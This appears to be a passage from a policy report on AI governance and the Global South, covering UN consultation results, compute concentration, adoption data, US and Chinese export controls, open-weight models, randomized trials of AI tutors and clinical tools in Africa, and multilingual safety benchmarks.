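Some critics of the safety agenda suspect that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its benefits or immediate harms.

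The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another.

However, the participants lived in the United States and Britain, where people had probably already read about both kinds of risk. Someone who had heard little about AI might react differently to a first headline about extinction. The experiments also measured worry, which isn't limited in the way money and time are. The complaint from the South is often about money, research posts and time on summit agendas, where an hour spent on loss of control leaves ministers less time for surveillance or data labelling. Testing that complaint would require records of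 budgets and agendas.

### The UN consultation

Before the Global Dialogue met in July 2026, the UN asked for written submissions on what it should discuss. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the UN received more than 1,500 submissions and that governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

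The disagreement may be much milder than it sounds. OECD (2026) reproduces the question in its own submission, which shows that respondents could select up to four of seven themes and were not asked to rank them. A theme that "ranked first" was therefore presumably the one that the largest number of respondents in a group selected. If 90 of 100 governments selected capacity-building and 85 selected safety, and the numbers were reversed among 100 charities, the UN could have described the result in the same words, even though most respondents in both groups wanted both. The press release gives no percentages, so the real gap could be this small or far larger.

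The labels are also broad. The United Nations describes capacity-building as including access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills. Safety was one option, human rights another, and transparency, accountability and human oversight a third, but a respondent who feared police surveillance could have chosen any of the three.

A technology company and a campaigner for a ban could both have ticked safety, so its first place does not show which rules respondents want. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association's submission, selects safety and capacity-building but not human rights or oversight, which it proposes to discuss under safety. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or the well-being of society.

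The press release does not break the priorities down by region either, but the totals allow a rough inference. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The UN has only 193 member states, so unless many governments wrote several times, at least 1,300 submissions came from contributors other than governments, including most of those from Asia and Africa. It is therefore unlikely that only Western organisations put safety first.

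This is not proof, because Asia includes Japan, and Asian and African organisations could have leaned towards capacity-building while a large Western minority swung the overall result the other way. Region may also explain part of the apparent split between governments and others. Most UN members are developing countries, so if each government answered once, the governments' result mostly reflects the South. European governments might have put safety first and been outnumbered.

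Still, a government and a campaign group in the same country have good reasons to disagree. Ministries would receive much of the money for capacity-building, and voters blame them for slow growth. Campaign groups hear from people harmed by AI systems, sometimes ones the government itself uses, such as Uganda's police cameras. Groups from the South made such demands themselves. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members include the Media Foundation for West Africa and Research ICT Africa, wanted the Dialogue to base its agenda on international law, including human rights law.

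Aneja and Gupta of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab go further and question the priority that governments chose. They criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is desirable in itself. They argue that this leaves out who profits as AI spreads and whether AI works in development projects at all.

If the disagreement does exist within countries as well as between them, it weakens the claim that safety is a Western concern that the South merely tolerates. It also means that who may speak affects the outcome. In the General Assembly, where only governments vote, capacity-building has an advantage it would lose in a meeting full of civil society groups. A donor that asks only the health ministry what a country needs will probably hear about computers and training, and may never hear from patients who want to know who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

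Campaign groups do not necessarily speak for the public. They are unelected, many depend on foreign donors, and their staff are likely to be more educated and more urban than the people they want to protect. Surveys could help show whether the public agrees more with its government or with these groups, but the large international ones have not asked people to choose between safer AI and more access to it.

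## Who holds computing power, who uses AI and who can be cut off

About two-thirds of generative AI users live in the Global South, if China is included. Most of the largest AI computers are in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. A user in any other country can therefore lose access to a model, or to the chips to run one, because of a decision in Washington or Beijing. This happened to users of two leading American models in June 2026.

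### Computing power

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. That 10 percent includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so very little is left for Africa, Latin America and the rest of developing Asia.

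The figure covers only the clusters researchers know about, so it misses any that companies hide. Chinese companies have had reason to be discreet since Washington began restricting their access to chips. The figure also leaves out small university machines, which may be all that a poor country has. Machines are counted in the country where they are located, even if their users are elsewhere. Chips that a Chinese laboratory rents in another Asian country therefore count towards that country's total, and American cloud servers used by a Brazilian start-up count towards the American total.

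The supply chain behind these machines is even more concentrated. The Panel names three companies that each have at least 80 percent of the world market for their step: ASML in Europe for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. A government that builds its own data centre can decide who uses it, but will still depend on these companies to replace the chips when they wear out.

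### How many people use AI

*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the broadest estimate of AI use, measured as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period covered. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from its own products, then adjusts for devices that run other systems and for each country's population and internet access. The estimate is probably least reliable where people use AI mainly on phones, since few phones run Microsoft's operating system.

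The figures for the second quarter come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release.

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
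| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide in AI use, which is true in percentage points. The relative gap has barely changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the year. Both descriptions are fair, and speakers who quote only one have usually chosen it to suit their argument.

In the second quarter, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI. For the Northern and Southern averages to combine to that figure, about a fifth of working-age people must live in the North, which puts roughly 68 percent of users in the South. China alone has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so Microsoft must be counting it in the South. If China's rate is close to the Southern average, the rest of the South still has about half of all users.

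Individual countries also differ widely from the averages. The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest rate, at over 70 percent, more than twice the American rate of 33 percent. South Africa's rate was 23.1 percent in the first quarter according to IT-Online, slightly above Japan's. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports a rate of only 13.4 percent for Thailand in the second quarter.

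Much of the gap in AI use between North and South comes from people who are not online. There are about 2.2 billion of them, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In Microsoft's data, 90 percent of people in the North use the internet, against 66 percent in the South. If the South matched the North's internet access and its new users adopted AI at the same rate as its current ones, AI use there would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing nearly half of the first-quarter gap. This estimate is optimistic because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

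AI use also depends on how well models work in local languages. Microsoft attributes fast growth in AI use in South Korea and Japan partly to models that work better in Korean and Japanese. Between two generations of OpenAI's models, the gap between English and Japanese scores on a common test of knowledge fell from 20 percentage points to 9. Speakers of smaller languages may have to wait much longer for similar improvements, because developers have less text to train on and fewer paying customers to attract.

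Anthropic's data instead measure how much people use a single product, its assistant Claude, which it does not offer in China. An index value of 1 means that a country's share of use matches its share of the working-age population. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Such a gap is partly to be expected, because a programmer who works with Claude all day adds far more to the index than a student who asks one question, whereas Microsoft would count each of them as one user.

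Anthropic found that 1 percent higher income per person went with 0.7 percent higher use of Claude per person, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use per person. Strauss (2026) objects in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The objection is useful to governments in that group because it suggests that policy can matter as much as income. It is weaker evidence against the worldwide pattern, because almost any relationship with income looks weaker among countries with similar incomes.

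A later Anthropic study examined a million conversations from one week in November 2025. It found no sign that the gap between countries with low and high use was closing or growing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. This is consistent with the steady ratio in Microsoft's figures.

### Who gains from it

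Economists usually begin with exposure, the share of jobs that contain many tasks AI could do or help with. *Gen-AI* (2024), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, puts exposure at about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. The measure includes both lawyers who would work faster with AI and typists who would lose their jobs to it. A low figure therefore means less disruption but also less to gain, so it can be cited in support of either framing.

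Another IMF paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), combined exposure with each country's readiness and its access to data and technology. It estimated that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could widen inequality between countries after decades of narrowing. UN Trade and Development's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* finds that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 percent of the world's private spending on research and development, which makes it likely that much of the profit will go to a few places.

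A small difference in growth rates can mean a large difference in money. If AI raised incomes by 5 percent in a country with an income of $50,000 per person and by 2.5 percent in one with $1,000, the average gain would be $2,500 a year in the first and $25 in the second. But nobody knows whether 5 percent is a realistic figure. The Panel cites one estimate that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. Most of the evidence behind such models comes from rich countries and large firms.

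Within poorer countries, the gains may go to very few people. Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's records to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in each occupation. In developing economies, virtually all of the value arose in what they call a small professional enclave. The records cover only Claude's users, who are a select group, so they would not include a market trader who asks a free chatbot on a phone about prices. The result still fits research on Latin America that the Panel cites, which found that the workers most exposed to generative AI are urban, educated and in formal jobs.

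People in poorer countries also use AI for different things. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework made up a larger share of Claude use in the lowest-income countries than elsewhere. This could benefit those countries in a few years if it helps students learn more, but usage records don't measure learning.

### Two American restrictions and a Chinese draft

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order explicitly said it did not create a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About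 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

Export controls developed around goods that cross a border, where officials can stop a shipment but can hardly retrieve it after it arrives. Access to a model that runs on its developer's servers is much easier to withdraw. If the company ends the service, any software abroad that relies on the model has to switch to another or stop working.

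It is unclear how many of the affected users lived in developing countries. India is the most likely to have had a large number, because it was among the five countries that used Claude most in November 2025, despite low use per person. An Indian software firm that had built a product on one of the two models had to find a substitute for 19 days. A rural clinic in Malawi was probably unaffected, as it was unlikely to need the most advanced model on the market. The order may have mattered more as a warning to buyers, and those in Britain and Japan had the same reason to worry as those in India. Cameron Kerry of Brookings called the order an "embargo" and argued that it damaged Washington's hopes of exporting American AI.

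The second restriction covers rented computing power. Chinese laboratories that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been using them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed an American licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule directly affects Chinese developers and the data-centre operators who serve them. Some operators may have to choose between Chinese customers and new American chips.

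It could also affect people who never rent a chip. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A hospital that has already downloaded one of Moonshot's open-weight models can keep using it, but might wait an extra six months or more for a better one. The rule is only weeks old, so the delay is still a forecast.

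China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

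The draft restricts control over Chinese models more than access to them. A health ministry in another country could keep using a restricted model over the internet, where the supplier can end the service at any time. It would need China's permission to install the same model in its own data centre, where it could keep patients' records in the country and would be harder to cut off. This would most affect governments that want sovereignty over their AI, few of which are in the West. It is impossible to tell from the draft how many such installations Beijing would refuse.

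The position of a health ministry therefore depends a good deal on how it runs its model:

| How the ministry runs the model | Who could cut it off | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a model on the developer's servers | The developer or its government, at once | Its own data, if it kept a copy |
| Foreign closed model installed in a local data centre | The exporting government before installation; afterwards the supplier, by refusing updates | Perhaps the installed version, depending on the contract |
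| Open-weight model on a foreign cloud service | The cloud company or its government | The model, which it can move to another host |
| Open-weight model on its own machines | Nobody abroad, though exporters can refuse new chips | A working system that slowly goes out of date |

### Open-weight models as a way out

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Chatham House says countries other than the United States and China face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. American companies face the same choice, and many have chosen the Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a congressional report which found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash adopt them because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The two Republican committee chairs behind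 the report call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Their fear of dependency is similar to the South Centre's, but they are worried about depending on China.

An AI model that is free to download still costs money to run. Suppose, as an invented example, that a foreign company charges one cent per question, while running a model on its own servers would cost a ministry $60,000 a year, including electricity and engineers. The ministry would save money by running the model itself only if it asked more than six million questions a year. A national health service might ask that many, but a district hospital would not. The hospital could still benefit from open weights by renting access to the model, because several cloud companies can offer the same one and compete on price.

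Local adaptation is a stronger argument. A ministry with engineers can train an open-weight model further on local disease patterns or on the way nurses really write, without the developer's permission. It cannot easily produce the next generation, though. The Panel points out that the weights alone are not enough to reproduce a model. A country that relies on Chinese releases therefore needs Chinese companies to keep publishing them, and Beijing's draft could let the government influence what they publish.

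The main safety objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them. If researchers discovered that a widely used medical model recommended a dangerous dose when nurses wrote in Chichewa, a language of Malawi, the developer of a hosted model could correct it for every clinic the same day. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version, but it would not know who had the old one, and a clinic without technical staff might keep using it for years. The open-weight developer could also do almost nothing about deliberate misuse, though the Panel considers even proprietary developers' control over their models insufficient at present.

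Central control lets a supplier repair a model overnight, but it also creates a safety problem because the supplier can change a model that a customer has already tested. A ministry that spent three months testing a hosted system in local languages might find that its nurses now use a different version. With open weights, the version that passed the test stays the same until the ministry replaces it. For a clinic, that stability could well matter more than the supplier's ability to intervene. That ability becomes more important for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because a user in one country could harm people in many others.

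Access to chips still limits what countries can do with AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* favours affordable "small AI", meaning systems for particular tasks that countries adapt to local languages and needs, over attempts to build frontier models. Small models run on modest hardware, so they also reduce exposure to export controls. Chatham House suggests that groups of countries pool their computing resources to manage with few chips. It points to an African "AI factory" initiative that prices its services in local currencies, which protects customers when their currency falls against the dollar.

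### How the two sides use these facts

Governments and groups that put capability first rely heavily on the 75 percent figure and the North–South gap in use, but they tend to leave out who uses AI within each country. If Fan and Nguyen are right, a government could double its national average for AI use by helping programmers in the capital without changing anything for farmers. Counting users also makes every new subscription look like progress, even when it makes a ministry easier to cut off. The South Centre avoids that mistake by asking for technology transfer and open-source AI as well as access.

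People who put risk first find the same concentration useful because, with so few chip makers and frontier developers, a handful of governments could enforce a limit on dangerous training. The June order showed how fast one government can remove a hosted model from the market. But advocates of such powers say much less about the foreign customers who lose a service and have no vote in the country that ended it. A rule could protect these customers with only modest drawbacks, for example by requiring notice before a withdrawal or keeping an older model available to hospitals.

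Open-weight models pose problems both for those who want restrictions and for those who favour open release. A limit on hosted models does not affect weights that people have already downloaded, and a ban on future releases would remove the best protection many countries have against being cut off. Those who favour open release rarely explain who would warn clinics that use a model if it turned out to be dangerous. A register of the public bodies using each model would help, and a health ministry could start one without waiting for a treaty.

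## Field trials of AI in health, education and business in poorer countries

Governments that put capability first expect AI to benefit the patients, pupils and businesses it reaches. Usage figures only count how many people have a tool, but researchers have tested whether AI helps them in several African countries. Pupils learned more in the three school trials described here, but there was no measurable average benefit for patients at a chain of Kenyan clinics or owners of small Kenyan businesses.

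In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who gets the tool. If schools chose, keen and well-run ones would probably sign up first, and their pupils might do better even without AI. A lottery spreads such schools across both groups, so any difference too large to be due to chance should come from the programme. But a programme can include much more than the AI, such as extra lessons or a technician, and the result also depends on what the other group was doing instead.

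Researchers usually report test results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of pupils typically score between 35 and 65. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations on that test is about four points, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class past a tenth of the others. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries in which the median gain was 0.10 standard deviations.

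### Tutoring in West African schools

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google DeepMind led in Sierra Leone in late 2025. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half the classes spent two of their four weekly lessons using Gemini, Google's AI model, in a mode that asks guiding questions and rarely gives the answer. Teachers introduced each topic, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

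The classes with Gemini ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead. Extra teaching time can't explain this, because Gemini replaced ordinary lessons. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that pupils there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

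Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The published estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.05 for one who started one standard deviation below. An appendix shows that the whole benefit came from grade 8. Grade 7 classes with Gemini scored slightly lower than those without it. Only 16 grade 7 classes took part, too few to establish harm, but the trial gives a ministry no evidence for buying the tool for younger pupils.

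The Gates Foundation and Google's charity, Google.org, supported the trial. Google has a stake in the result, but it published its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company to write the tests and score them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. A greater concern for a ministry is that every school had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. A national programme would have to pay for these monitors or manage without them.

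In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested after-school English sessions at nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 volunteered, and half of them, chosen by lottery, got up to twelve 90-minute sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs, supervised by a teacher. The Mastercard Foundation funded the trial.

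Pupils in the programme gained 0.24 standard deviations in English. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' regular English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had, so they had not merely practised for the researchers' test. The headline figure of 0.31 is less informative because it includes questions about AI and computers, which the programme had given pupils a chance to learn about.

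The comparison group got no extra sessions, so pupils with Copilot had up to 18 more hours of supervised English. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the gain they would have made with a teacher and a workbook. Among the 1,328 pupils in the lottery, 64 percent of those offered the programme took the final test, but only 50 percent of the others did. The gain remains positive when De Simone and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about the pupils who missed the test, but it is less robust to leaving out one large school, which cuts the headline figure to 0.16.

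Girls, stronger pupils and pupils from better-off homes gained most, although the result for girls may depend on a single girls' school. De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The upper figure would lift an average pupil above about 98 percent of the others, and a six-week trial is far too short to support a projection that large.

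*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gain from Ghana, 0.36 standard deviations among about 500 pupils. For an hour a week during study hall, pupils in the programme used a phone to practise mathematics with Rori, an AI tutor on WhatsApp. The comparison pupils had the same mathematics classes but no Rori, so this trial too measures the combined effect of the tutor and extra practice. One co-author works for Rising Academies, the school company that developed Rori.

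### Why pupils in Tennessee gained less

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Over two school years, pupils who were behind in mathematics used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. Research councils and foundations funded the trial, and Khan Academy did not design or run it.

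Pupils made little use of the tutor. The typical pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of sessions where they got an answer wrong. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In the post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers to "anchor on" 0.14 standard deviations, the estimate for pupils who took part for a full year. Even that figure does not show that the AI helped, because it includes the effect of all the ordinary practice.

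Younger American pupils used AI even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) covers two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils expected to use the platform on their own never did, even though time was set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. When human tutors encouraged pupils to use it, use rose by a few minutes, but their reading did not improve.

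In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers built the lesson around Gemini, so pupils could not easily ignore it. Sixty-nine percent of pupils in those classes reached the intended 12 hours. Supervision also matters for software without generative AI. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). They found that the large gains came from helping schools organise and supervise its use.

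The comparison groups also differed. Pupils in Tennessee who did not get Khanmigo still had small-group teaching and often other mathematics software, whereas Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers. AI may therefore help most where the alternatives are worst, which would support the capability-focused framing. But cheaper tools could also help most in those places. De Simone and colleagues cite an Indian after-school programme that used adaptive software older than today's chatbots and raised mathematics scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months.

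AI can also make pupils learn less. De Simone and colleagues, like Oreopoulos and Low, describe an experiment in Türkiye in which high school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints avoided this harm. Guided use doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes one trial in which guided use raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use did almost nothing, and another in which neither made a clear difference.

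Some of the better results come from letting teachers decide how AI is used in their courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students whose instructors each designed an AI tool for their own course. This approach is nearly the opposite of a ministry buying one chatbot for every school.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

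Penda Health is a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice they may ignore, and red for a warning they must read before they continue.

Two studies in 2025 gave an AI clinical decision support tool to about half of the clinical officers, chosen at random. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) looked mainly for errors, while *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2025) focused on patient outcomes.

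| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Personal coaching after the first month | No added incentives |
| Clinicians' work | 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment | More appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, fuller notes |
| Patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days, against 4.3% without the tool; could be chance | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool; could be chance |
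| Who paid | OpenAI, which took part in the analysis | The Gates Foundation; OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial |

In the first study, which made the tool famous, doctors counted errors by reading only the notes from each visit. This is a weakness because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

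Coaching seems to have mattered a great deal. Treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent in the first month, which could have been chance, but by 13 percent after Penda made the tool faster and began showing clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved.

The second study is better evidence about patients. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering a missed diagnosis. The raw rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups of clinicians saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that would be between 5,200 fewer failures and 400 more. The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but could easily have missed a modest one, because its sample was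 sized to detect only a halving of the failure rate.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. The panel also judged 4 percent of the warnings unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so a clinician who followed every warning would sometimes act on bad advice.

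A trial of this size provides little evidence about rare events, good or bad. Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch a sign of a heart defect in a baby who, she says, "would have just gone home" (Michigan Public, 2026). Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but they warn that this does not prove the two kinds of care equally safe.

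The model itself cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that clinics with the tool saved on antibiotics. At that price, even a small benefit would be worth having. However, the four cents do not cover the electronic records that Penda introduced in 2017 or the staff who adapted and maintained the tool, and a rural public clinic might have neither. Penda had also raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent within a year through simple automatic reminders, which did not use AI, and other efforts to improve care. This probably left less for AI Consult to improve, and it suggests that a clinic with less money might try measures like these first.

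### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan business owners in trades such as food, farming and car washing. Between May and November 2023, half of them could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. Four in five had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

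Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect on revenue and profit. Businesses that had been doing well gained just over 15 percent, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. If the groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 3.5 percent, and a government that looked only at that average would miss the businesses that did worse.

The stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. They differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. A better model might give bad advice less often, but it would not supply the judgement or experience that the weaker owners seem to have lacked. This is a serious problem for programmes that promise to help the poorest through AI alone.

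### Whether to wait

The school trials allow an estimate of how much pupils lose when schools don't use AI. If a ministry could reproduce the Sierra Leone result, its pupils would miss out on roughly a normal year's learning for each year of delay. The clinic trial gives much less reason to hurry, because patients may not have benefited in the two weeks that researchers followed them.

Few ministries could count on reproducing the Sierra Leone result. It came from 12 schools with a monitor in each, and nobody has shown that the gain lasts. Teachers described children rushing to class, and some of that excitement would probably fade. It may not all fade, since the gains in Tennessee were larger in the second year, when pupils practised more. The trials also tested older models. Newer ones should give better answers, but that helps little if pupils don't ask questions and clinicians ignore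 the warnings.

A national programme would also make schools dependent on a supplier, and trials lasting a few weeks cannot measure the drawbacks of that. Google replaced the model behind Gemini during the Sierra Leone trial, so pupils used one version for six weeks and another for the last three, though the change may well have helped them. The Nigerian programme was cheap partly because Copilot was free, and Microsoft could start charging for it.

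A government can start using an AI tool before the evidence is perfect and test it during the rollout. It could use a lottery to decide which districts start this year and which start next year, then compare the two groups before the second begins. If it gave some of the waiting districts extra lessons or simple reminders without AI, it would also learn whether it needed the AI.

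## Safety tests and incident records outside the West

Most AI models that researchers have tested respond less safely in African languages than in English, and AI systems and the industry that builds them have already harmed people in the Global South. AI risk is therefore already a concern in the Global South too, but the evidence is patchy. Language tests measure how a model answers a written request, not what happens when someone acts on the answer. Incident records miss much of what happens in places that English-speaking journalists seldom cover.

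### Tests in African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers in English with their answers in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. An AI model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, and native speakers checked them. Each scenario led to two harmless and two harmful requests, for about 2,000 requests per language. A good response helped with a harmless request or declined a harmful one.

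Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 2,500 responses from each model. People who checked a sample agreed with it more than 87 percent of the time. These are the scores out of 100 for handling safety and risk in six of the ten models:

| Model | How users get it | African languages | English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's servers | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's servers | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5 |
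| Gemma 4 31B | Open weights | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | Open weights, adapted to African languages | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Open weights | 46.3 | 82.2 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open weights | 32.2 | 76.0 | 44 |

The 2-point gap for GPT-5.6 Luna suggests that developers can make a model almost as safe in these languages as in English. The judge comes from the same company and may have favoured Luna, but that would probably have raised its scores in every language, so it doesn't explain the small gap.

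The results are more discouraging for countries that want open-weight models in case they lose access to hosted ones. A ministry that switched to a small open model would gain independence but might lose a good deal of safety in the languages its patients speak. Size probably explains part of the difference, since the open models in this comparison are small enough to run on modest hardware. The judge did not score the largest Chinese models. On the simpler task of telling safe requests from unsafe ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about 15 points worse in African languages than in English.

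A model can get a low score without helping anyone do harm. Azime and colleagues often found answers too garbled or incomplete to be useful. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74 for language quality in English and 8 in the African languages. A test that counted every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make such a model look safer than it is. If a developer improved its Twi without improving its safety training, the model could become more dangerous.

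Azime and colleagues also trained a small filter to recognise unsafe requests, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A country with few chips could run a filter like this. The Lacuna Fund and Google's charity supported the work, and Google's models were among those tested.

### South Asian and Caribbean languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 requests in each of 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. The requests covered subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and a quarter were harmless controls. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and bilingual reviewers checked 5 percent of the responses. Overall, 18.7 percent of responses were unsafe, but the rate ranged from 1 percent for Grok-3 to almost 50 percent for Qwen 1.5, a small, older model. The scores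 don't include English, so they don't directly show a gap between English and the South Asian languages that could be compared with the African results.

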